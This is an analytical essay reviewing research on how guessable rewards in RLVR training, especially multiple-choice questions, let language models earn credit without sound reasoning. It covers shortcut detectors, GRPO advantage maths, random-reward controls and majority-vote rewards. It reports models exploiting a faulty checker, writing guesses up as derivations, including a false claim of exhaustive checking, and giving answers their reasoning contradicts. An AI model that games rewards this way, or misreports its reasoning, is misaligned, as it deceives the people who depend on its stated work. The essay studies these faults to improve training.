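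They call a correct answer "solution hacking" when, at an essential step, the model replaced the reasoning the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess, a remembered result or a bare assertion. The technique alone doesn't determine whether an answer counts as solution hacking. Trying candidate roots is acceptable if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility, but proposing an answer from memory and checking that it fits one of the conditions is solution hacking.

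The detector was a panel of three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) that read each solution without the reference answer and voted on whether it took a shortcut. The share of correct answers they flagged ranged from 8.2% for solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for solutions by GPT-4.1.

The highest and lowest figures in that range are both uncertain. GPT-4.1 got only about 10% of the problems right, so its 44.1% is based on roughly 30 answers, and the next highest figure is 28.8%. Gemini, at the low end, was one of the three judges. Judges didn't vote on their own solutions, so both other judges had to flag a Gemini solution for it to count, whereas two votes out of three were enough for most models.

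Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate ranged from 16% on PHYBench to 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest this might be because integers are easier to search for and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject. Most of the flagged solutions weren't searches through a small set of numbers. In physics, the usual shortcut was to assert a formula that the model should have derived, and in chemistry it was to name a compound from memory and check it against the data.

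One of their chemistry cases shows the fault they mean. Asked to identify a thallium salt, a model remembered thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, but never calculated the percentage for any other salt. In a mathematics case, the model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as "known", tested it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and then applied it to 1,038.

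Ren and colleagues' main mathematics example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer, though Ren and colleagues object that it shows only that the candidate matches the product. They also object to the method, because the model didn't use the number theory the problem was supposed to test. Their own rule allows testing candidates when that is the accepted method and the check is conclusive. The check is conclusive here, so whether the solution is legitimate depends on whether the method counts as accepted.

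Subtracting all the flagged solutions from the model's score may therefore be reasonable when judging whether it can derive answers, but not when judging whether its answers can be trusted.

### Is the count a lower bound?

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. To test the detector, they had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions and used 293 of them in the comparison. The detector flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean (17%) and missed 40 of the 103 that the experts considered shortcuts (39%). Since there were more misses than false alarms, they conclude that the detector undercounts shortcuts.

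That conclusion depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose the same error rates apply to 1,000 solutions of which 200 are shortcuts. The detector finds 122 of the 200 and wrongly flags 135 of the other 800, so it reports 257, well above the true number. In general, if the true rate is t, the detector reports

0.17 + 0.44t.

This is the earlier formula for grading programs. The detector's reported rate equals the true rate at about 30%. The detector overcounts when the true rate is lower than that and undercounts when it is higher. The experts labelled 35% of their sample as shortcuts, which is just inside the range where the detector undercounts.

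Running the formula backwards gives the true rate that each reported rate would imply.

| Model | Flagged among correct answers | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.8% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | below zero |

A rate below zero is impossible, so the error rates can't be the same everywhere. The detector flagged only 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy problems, so it can hardly have raised false alarms on 17% of them. Easy problems usually get textbook derivations, which contain little that a detector would flag. The error rates may also differ between models. All 300 labelled solutions came from the three models that serve as judges, so nobody has measured the error rates for the other eight models, where two votes out of three are enough.

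The way Ren and colleagues chose the 300 solutions also favours their claim. They deliberately included 107 that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. As a result, the sample has too many clean solutions that look suspicious, which exaggerates the false alarms, and too few shortcuts that look clean, which hides misses.

A standard way to correct for this is to have experts estimate the share of shortcuts among both flagged and unflagged solutions, then weight the two shares by how common each group is in the full collection. Ren and colleagues did this for the earlier detector, a single model, on the three strongest models of their first round. The estimated share of shortcuts rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

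This supports a lower bound much better than the count of misses does, but it is not conclusive. Only one expert labelled each solution, and every clean solution wrongly labelled a shortcut raises the corrected rate. This evidence also covers all solutions, right or wrong, while the figures of 8.2% to 44.1% cover only correct answers. For correct answers, I don't think the data show whether the detector counts too many shortcuts or too few.

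### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If the flagged answers were beyond the models' ability, forbidding shortcuts should remove them without reducing the number of sound solutions. Ren and colleagues tried four instructions on the three judge models, using 1,008 solutions to hard problems. All four allowed the model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. One listed forbidden shortcuts, and another required the model to show that no other answer was possible. A third described how the solution would be graded but permitted a complete search where that is the intended method. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting and to label each key step as derived or guessed.

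| Instruction | Correct | Correct and not flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explain the grading, allow complete searches | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Show that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Name the method first, label the steps | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The first three instructions worked roughly as hoped. They lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points but hardly changed the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged. On the contest mathematics problems, asking for a demonstration even raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had taken shortcuts on some problems where they could have produced a derivation.

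Ren and colleagues write that the score "mostly disappears" once the shortcut is gone, but the strictest instruction also removed correct answers that the detector had not flagged. These accounted for 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost overall, and 5.8 of the 6.9 points lost in physics. The models had taken few successful shortcuts in physics, so the instruction mainly made them give up on problems that they could solve.

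A fall in flagged answers can also mean that the models hide their guesses better. Ren and colleagues included the option to abstain partly for this reason. The detector and the instructions come from the same expert labels, so a model that follows the instructions learns what the detector looks for. Detectors also tend to miss guesses written up as derivations. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The earlier detector accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

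## What does a reward that can be guessed teach a model?

In a test, a lucky guess only adds a point to a score. In training it also changes the model.

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. Once the check has given each response in a question's group a reward r of 1 or 0, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

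A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in responses with a positive advantage, and lowers it in responses with a negative one. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a bad step in a rewarded response is reinforced as much as a good one.

If a model can't solve a four-option question and picks a letter at random, a group of eight rollouts has about a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of being all wrong and almost no chance of being all right. The other 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so they cause an update. If two rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

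If the answer could not be guessed, all eight rollouts would get 0, every advantage would be 0, and the model would not change. Blind guessing causes an update in 57% of groups when there are ten options, 99% when the question is yes/no, and less than 1% when the answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

Some training recipes discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi note. This filter also removes questions that are too hard for the model, but only if their answers are hard to guess. It would keep nine out of ten groups from the unsolvable four-option question.

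### When guessing is noise and when it is bias

If the model picks its letter at random, its reasoning is unrelated to which rollouts earn the reward. In the group with two right answers, a given line of reasoning has a 25% chance of an advantage of +1.73 and a 75% chance of −0.58, which averages to zero. Each update still changes the reasoning, but over many groups the changes have no consistent direction. The reward does depend on the letter, so the model becomes more likely to give the correct letter for this particular question, which it can do by memorising the answer.

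Bias enters when some ways of writing a response lead to the right letter more often than others. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes the guess rate as a mixture of random guessing, which succeeds 1/n of the time with n options, and a systematic preference for the correct option. With a weight λ on random guessing and a preference s, that gives

g = λ/n + (1 − λ)s.

The random part only adds noise, but if the preference goes with a recognisable kind of reasoning, the update will reinforce that kind.

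Elimination is one such case. Suppose half of the rollouts rule out two of the four options and guess between the rest, while the other half attempt a derivation, fail and pick at random. The first half are right 50% of the time and the second half 25%. In a large group, their average advantages are +0.26 and −0.26, so training shifts the model towards elimination.

Training can also favour short guesses, even with no bonus for brevity, because a long response may hit the length limit before it reaches an answer. If 40% of long attempts hit the limit and the rest end in one of four letters at random, long attempts succeed 15% of the time and short guesses 25%, so the update favours guessing early. The same happens if honest attempts tend to end at a tempting distractor, such as the 475 in the counting problem.

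Whether a model learns to guess depends on whether guessing earns more reward than trying to solve the question. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a faulty check accepted responses that contained "python". The model learned to exploit this, and only 0.6% of its answers were right on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When a trigger worked only half of the time, the model did not learn to use it, because it offered too little advantage. A yes/no guess also earns the reward half of the time, so guessing earns less than trying for a model that can solve 80% of the questions and more for a model that can solve 20%.

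Undeserved rewards can therefore be common without doing much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a model wrote programs that weak tests sometimes wrongly accepted. Of the rewarded rollouts, 8.82% failed stricter tests, although an audit confirmed that the code was wrong in only about half of these cases. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with repaired tests. But the share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training, so the model had not learned to exploit the weak tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

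### When some of the rollouts are sound

Now suppose that 20% of the rollouts contain sound reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the other 80% contain flawed reasoning and reach it at the guess rate. The table gives the average advantages in a group large enough for the mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

| Answer space | g | Sound rollouts | Flawed rollouts | Gap | Flawed share of rewarded rollouts |
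|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguessable | 0 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0% |
| Ten options | 0.1 | +1.60 | −0.40 | 2.00 | 29% |
| Four options | 0.25 | +1.22 | −0.31 | 1.53 | 50% |
| Yes/no | 0.5 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.02 | 67% |

On average, the update still favours sound reasoning in every row. But with four options, half of the rewarded rollouts are flawed, and each gets the same +1.22 as a sound one. The average for flawed rollouts is negative only because those that guess wrong get −0.82 each.

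Gupta and Joshi analyse such errors through the false-positive rate, the probability that a check rewards a response that should fail. If the aim is sound reasoning, the false-positive rate here is g. It acts as a constant bonus, which subtracting the group mean removes, leaving a difference in reward of 1 − g between sound and flawed rollouts. This difference is again Youden's J, for a check that never rejects a sound rollout. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the gap in the table.

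A guess rate of 0.25 leaves J at 0.75, and some models have learned from much worse signals. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which cuts J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were reversed. In a coding experiment, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same J.

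The loss is greatest on questions that the model rarely solves, as the solve-or-guess model predicts. If only 1% of rollouts are sound and the answer can't be guessed, a sound rollout will usually be the only one in its group to earn a reward. At the same 1% rate, but with four options to guess from, about 25 of every 26 rewarded rollouts are flawed.

### The case that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning

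Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this kind of calculation into a theorem. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for incorrect reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

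correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

Whenever α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct reasoning steadily more common, even though the reasoning itself is never checked. The table above shows the special case p = 0.2, α = 1 and β = g.

The theorem assumes that the group is large enough for stable averages, that its rewards are mixed, and that α exceeds β. Blind guessing can't raise β as high as α as long as correct reasoning usually leads to the right answer, but a reliable shortcut can. If a long derivation contains a slip 30% of the time, substituting the options into the question always works, and substitution counts as incorrect reasoning, then α is 0.7 and β is 1. Wen and colleagues accept that a bias from pre-training can lead to right answers by coincidence, and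 that training may then reinforce that bias.

The theorem also applies only to the average of all incorrect reasoning, and some kinds can do much better than that average. Suppose 5% of rollouts are sound, 45% eliminate two options and guess, and 50% are misled by a tempting distractor and are right only 10% of the time. Their average advantages are +1.44, +0.37 and −0.48. The average for incorrect reasoning is below zero, as the theorem requires, but the update still makes elimination more common. Sound reasoning has the largest advantage and should become the most common if training continues long enough. But about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no sound rollout, and in those groups elimination has the highest expected reward.

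A positive average advantage does not guarantee that a behaviour becomes more common in a real network, because the same parameters produce every response, so an update that changes one response also changes others. Wen and colleagues say that the theorem covers only the training questions.

To test the idea, they needed a measure that lucky answers couldn't inflate. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 responses per question. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RLVR-trained model and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RLVR-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K.

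The correction matters at such large values of K because AIME has only 1,000 possible integer answers, and blind guessing among them gives a pass@1024 of 64%. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, which is a weakness because a small judge may prefer the trained model's tidier writing. However, Wen and colleagues checked each response several times, and the trained model still scored highly when every check had to pass.

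When they repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, while a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This happened even on questions with integer answers, and none of these results test the theorem at the guess rates of a multiple-choice question.

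### Better answers without better reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether trained models use their reasoning at all. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are nearly the same throughout, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

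Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answering did about as well, with an average lead of 5 points. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points ahead.

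This is consistent with the theorem. If a model can get the answer without its reasoning, then good and bad reasoning lead to the right answer equally often, so α equals β and the reward doesn't reinforce good reasoning over bad. The reasoning can then get worse without lowering the reward, as it did on the subsequence puzzle in the previous section.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that the reasoning a model starts with matters. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers trained the model before RLVR on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, without the answers. After RLVR, sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy also ended higher. The experiment is not mainly evidence about guessing, because the researchers preferred tasks with many possible answers to yes/no tasks. That choice also limits chance agreement in the sufficiency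 measure, which has no correction for it. On a yes/no task, two unrelated guesses by GPT-4o-mini would agree half of the time.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, looked for a cruder fault, in which the final answer contradicts the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning derives −11, but the model answers 10 and earns the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, with eight rollouts per question, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A language model judged whether each answer followed from its reasoning.

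| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer, plus a ranking of the correct rollouts by reasoning | 55.9% | 54.7% |

With the answer-only reward, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, and nearly all of the gain came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support. Accuracy with consistent reasoning rose to 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of inconsistent responses, right or wrong, rose from 6% to 19%. The ranking reward did better on both accuracy and consistency, so the gain in accuracy didn't require the loss of consistency seen with the answer-only reward.

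Guessable answers could encourage inconsistency on the questions a model can't solve, because the update compares responses to the same question. If the model's derivation always goes wrong, a response that sticks to it never earns a reward, while one that drops it and guesses among four options earns a reward a quarter of the time. This could explain why inconsistency did not become rarer, although the theorem at first seems to predict that it would, given that inconsistent responses were right about a third of the time at the end of training and consistent ones nearly 60% of the time. The obvious test of this explanation would be to separate the results by answer format, which Jia and colleagues did not do.

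Developers who train on multiple-choice questions have seen similar faults. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), the model picks the correct option on a physics question about two pairs of magnets after wrongly saying that two facing south poles attract. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions. It reports that complex medical problems in this format often have simple, guessable answers, and that the model was liable to learn right answers without the clinical logic. It doesn't count how often this happened.

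### Why gains need a random-reward control

A rise in test scores after training with a guessable reward may be unrelated to what the reward measured. Random rewards show this most clearly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define a random reward as a coin flip that ignores the response, and prove that the resulting advantages are symmetric around zero. As with blind guessing, the updates have no average direction. Yet in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

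One explanation is contamination, since training on random rewards might simply bring out memorised solutions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of them, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete under 4%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily under correct rewards, but training was unstable under random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that spurious rewards, meaning any unrelated to correctness, produced large gains for Qwen3-8B and none for comparable Llama and OLMo models. It also attributes the gains to memorised data.

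But contamination can't fully explain the gains, because Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They also examined whether clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, could explain them. Clipping allows larger changes in probability for responses that the model is already likely to produce, but they calculated that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to accurate models, which produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

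Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that suggestion with two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one saved at the end of its main pre-training and one slightly later, after the developers had switched to more selective data. Both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong responses, so that number can't explain the difference. The test problems were synthetic, which makes memorisation an unlikely cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and on the information in the prompt. In another test, they trained a somewhat later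 version on prompts whose questions were random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run, but when the whole prompt was random, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Results varied widely between runs. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run out of 16 rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A researcher who ran a random-reward control only once could easily conclude that random rewards do nothing, or that they produce large gains.

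On a question that the model can't solve, a multiple-choice reward is close to a random one, except that it is given a quarter of the time instead of half. A fair control would train the same model on the same questions and reward the same share of rollouts, chosen at random, over several runs. If multiple-choice training adds 12 points and the control adds 9, only 3 points are evidence that the model learned anything from the correct letters. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward baselines, more than one family of models, and benchmarks newer than the model. In their review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

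### Rewards from the model's own majority answer

Some methods use no reference answers. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question 64 times, and responses that match the most common final answer earn the reward. Zuo and colleagues trained the model this way on the unlabelled questions of each benchmark and then tested it on the same questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | GPQA Diamond, before and after |
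|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Rewarding responses that match the majority answer produces large gains on AIME, where each question has a thousand possible answers, and small gains on GPQA, where each has four. One reason is that a wrong majority does less harm when wrong answers are scattered. If the true answer is 204 and the majority answer is 117, a response of 350 still correctly gets 0. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

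With four options, wrong answers can fall on only three letters. If a model guesses blindly 64 times, the most common letter will get about 20 votes by chance, and three times out of four it will be wrong. When it is wrong, the method rewards those 20 responses and penalises the 15 or so correct ones. Averaged over all the questions the model guesses on, only about 60% of the rewards are correct.

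The difference probably has other causes besides the answer space. GPQA tests science, two of the six models specialise in mathematics, and changes of a few points on 198 questions are within sampling error. But before training, four of the six models scored within 7 points of blind guessing on GPQA, so their majority answers can't have contained much information.

Adding votes doesn't fix a majority-vote reward when the model prefers the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the error of a majority vote on two-answer questions into sampling variation, which shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows, and bias, which remains. If each response is right 40% of the time, the majority of 15 votes is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority of 63 votes about 95% of the time. The extra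 votes make the wrong answer look more certain, and nobody can tell it from a right one without outside information.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions as they trained small models with majority-vote rewards. The questions were ten-option items from MMLU-Pro, which the models answered with only a letter. Each question ended with nearly all the probability on one letter, and in the sets where they continued training, none of the 1,792 settled questions switched to a different letter. On hard questions, the letter they settled on was often wrong.

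Which letter wins depends partly on luck. When two letters start close together, a few early groups can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' theory, the runner-up wins if the accumulated sampling noise exceeds the initial gap. In a real network the letters also share parameters, so lowering the probability of the other eight can also lower that of one of the two leaders. Once Hwang and colleagues included this effect, they could forecast the winners before training more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes could. They studied models that answered with only a letter, and a model that reasons first may behave differently.

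The damage can also spread from one question to the next. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply. By then the model was giving the same final answer to every question in a batch, which guarantees perfect agreement. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

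Ye and colleagues' remedy is to leave the final answer out of the update, so the reward changes only the reasoning and formatting. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward proportional to each answer's share of the votes, and added extra votes from comparisons between pairs of responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over nine benchmarks was 43.3% with these changes, 41.4% with majority voting and 43.9% with reference answers. The majority-voting figure overstates how well that method works, because it comes from the best point before the collapse, which the researchers could find only with labelled questions. Leaving out the answer keeps training stable, but it can't correct a majority answer that is wrong from the start. That requires some outside check, though not on every problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse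 when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

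## Should multiple-choice questions be used to train reasoning?

Developers who have multiple-choice questions can discard them, rewrite them as free-form questions, or keep them and try to make the options harder to exploit. Discarding them prevents rewards for lucky guesses, but outside mathematics and programming it removes training data that is hard to replace. In medicine, for example, exam questions are one of the few plentiful sources of answers that a program can check.

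### Discarding and rewriting

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, which argues for keeping the multiple-choice format, reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking discarded or converted such questions. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi k1.5, left out multiple-choice and true/false questions because a model can get them right by faulty reasoning. To find other questions that were easy to guess, it had a model answer each one without writing any reasoning, and dropped the question if any of the model's eight attempts was right.

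Blind guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so this filter would have removed most multiple-choice questions anyway. With a thousand possible integer answers, the chance is 0.8%, so the filter mainly removes questions with predictable answers. It also removes questions that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, but the model has little left to learn from those.

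*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that ByteDance converted multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones to eliminate guessing. ByteDance also dropped every problem that another of its models solved in all of its attempts. That filter removes easy problems but few guessable ones, since a model that guesses rarely gets every attempt right. Where possible, ByteDance changed mathematics problems to have integer answers, which simplifies grading but narrows the range of possible answers again.

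Another ByteDance project, *StructVRM*, sometimes splits a multiple-choice question into true/false statements, one for each option. The reward is the share of statements the model gets right. If one option out of four is correct, a model that always answers "false" scores 0.75, whereas picking a letter at random on the original question scores 0.25 on average. Splitting the question gives credit for partial knowledge, but it can also raise the reward for answering without reading the question.

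Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, measured the effect of rewriting multiple-choice questions as free-form ones. About half of their 588,645 training questions were multiple choice. They removed the options, discarded questions that made no sense without them, and kept only questions with answers of ten words or fewer so that a simple program could check them. Training on free-form questions alone gave an average score 1.21% higher than training on a mixture of formats. The gain is small, but at least four of their seven tests were multiple choice, which should have favoured the mixture. In a separate experiment, they removed the questions that smaller models could solve, and the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose by 2.15%.

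They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Format | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2% | 31.8% | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| MMLU training questions | Multiple choice | 69.8% | 32.8% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| CrossThink-QA | Multiple choice | 70.5% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| CrossThink-Math | Free-form | 54.0% | 18.7% | 77.2% | 41.5% |
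| NuminaMath | Free-form | 72.9% | 33.8% | 76.2% | 53.1% |

The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain why training on MMLU lowered the MATH-500 score from 48.3% to 22.0%, because training on CrossThink-QA, which is also multiple choice, raised that score. Training on MMLU questions even lowered the score on MMLU itself, so something else about that data must have done harm.

Free-form training can likewise lower scores on multiple-choice tests. After training on CrossThink-Math, the model scored 18.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it had stopped answering with a letter. Scores after training on a single dataset therefore partly measure whether the model still answers in the format the test requires.

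### Medical reasoning from letters alone

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the answer letters when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 medical exam questions, most with more than four options. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the questions and their correct answers.

The two models did about equally well on new questions from the same exams, but on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning was about 8 points more accurate. Some of that lead may come from reasoning before answering, because the fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately. Both tests were multiple choice, so the results don't show that the model could answer medical questions without options.

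At the start of training, the model ignored the required format for its written reasoning, and then it followed the format at great length. Later it began to state the answer first, such as "The correct answer is C", and then justify it briefly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. They tried to penalise it, but the model found other ways to reveal the answer early. When they penalised wrong answers instead, accuracy fell slightly and the behaviour became more common. By the end of training, most responses had returned to concise reasoning, though some still revealed the answer early.

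"Hacking" may be too strong a word, because the reward is for the correct letter, and a model that remembers which drug treats a condition doesn't need to derive the answer. Still, the reward gave the model no incentive to keep its reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the behaviour is unique to multiple choice, but reasoning also disappeared on Alam and Rastogi's subsequence puzzle, where the answer was an integer and the model saw no options.

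### Does the number of options matter?

The researchers behind *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* argue that developers should improve the options instead of removing them. They start from the formula for the guess rate given earlier, in which the chance of choosing correctly after flawed reasoning is

(1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight on random guessing, and s is the model's preference for the correct option despite its flawed reasoning. The value of s is high if the distractors are easy to reject and low if they match the mistakes the model tends to make.

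Suppose λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, flawed reasoning receives the reward 42.5% of the time. Using ten options lowers this only to 35% if s stays the same. Keeping four options but finding distractors that reduce s to 0.1 lowers it to 17.5%, which is below the 25% rate for blind guessing.

To test the effect of the number of options, the researchers took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two models on each version and tested them on all five.

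| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, two-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tests | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 77.6% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
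| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 48.4% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

The researchers conclude that the number of options matters less than people think, and that training should use the same number as the test. Their table supports this for four or more options, where Llama's averages differ by less than a point and Qwen2's show no clear trend. But on the ten-option test, Llama scored 6.2 points lower when trained with two options than when trained with ten, and Qwen2 scored 3.4 points lower.

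Some of that gap arose because both models, after two-option training, picked A and B too often even when there were ten options. The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, suggest that two-option training also teaches less. Before training, it scored 81.9% with two options and 62.6% with ten. Two-option training raised these scores to 86.1% and 62.9%, so nearly all of the gain was on two-option questions. Ten-option training instead raised them to 83.8% and 67.9%.

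The number of options also affects how often the reward is undeserved. In a sample of responses, 24.1% earned a reward despite flawed reasoning when questions had two options, compared with 9.5% when they had ten. A language model judged the reasoning, and people checked its judgements. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the number of options matters little.

The extra options do not have to come from experts. When Llama itself wrote the eight missing distractors for the two-option questions, its accuracy on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1%. Qwen2's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, slightly above its score after training on the original ten options. Distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, worked about as well.

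### Choosing and writing harder distractors

The researchers define a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong answers that match it. They estimated this by having a model answer each question eight times. They then made two-option questions with the strongest, the weakest or a random distractor, trained models on them, and tested the models on ten-option questions.

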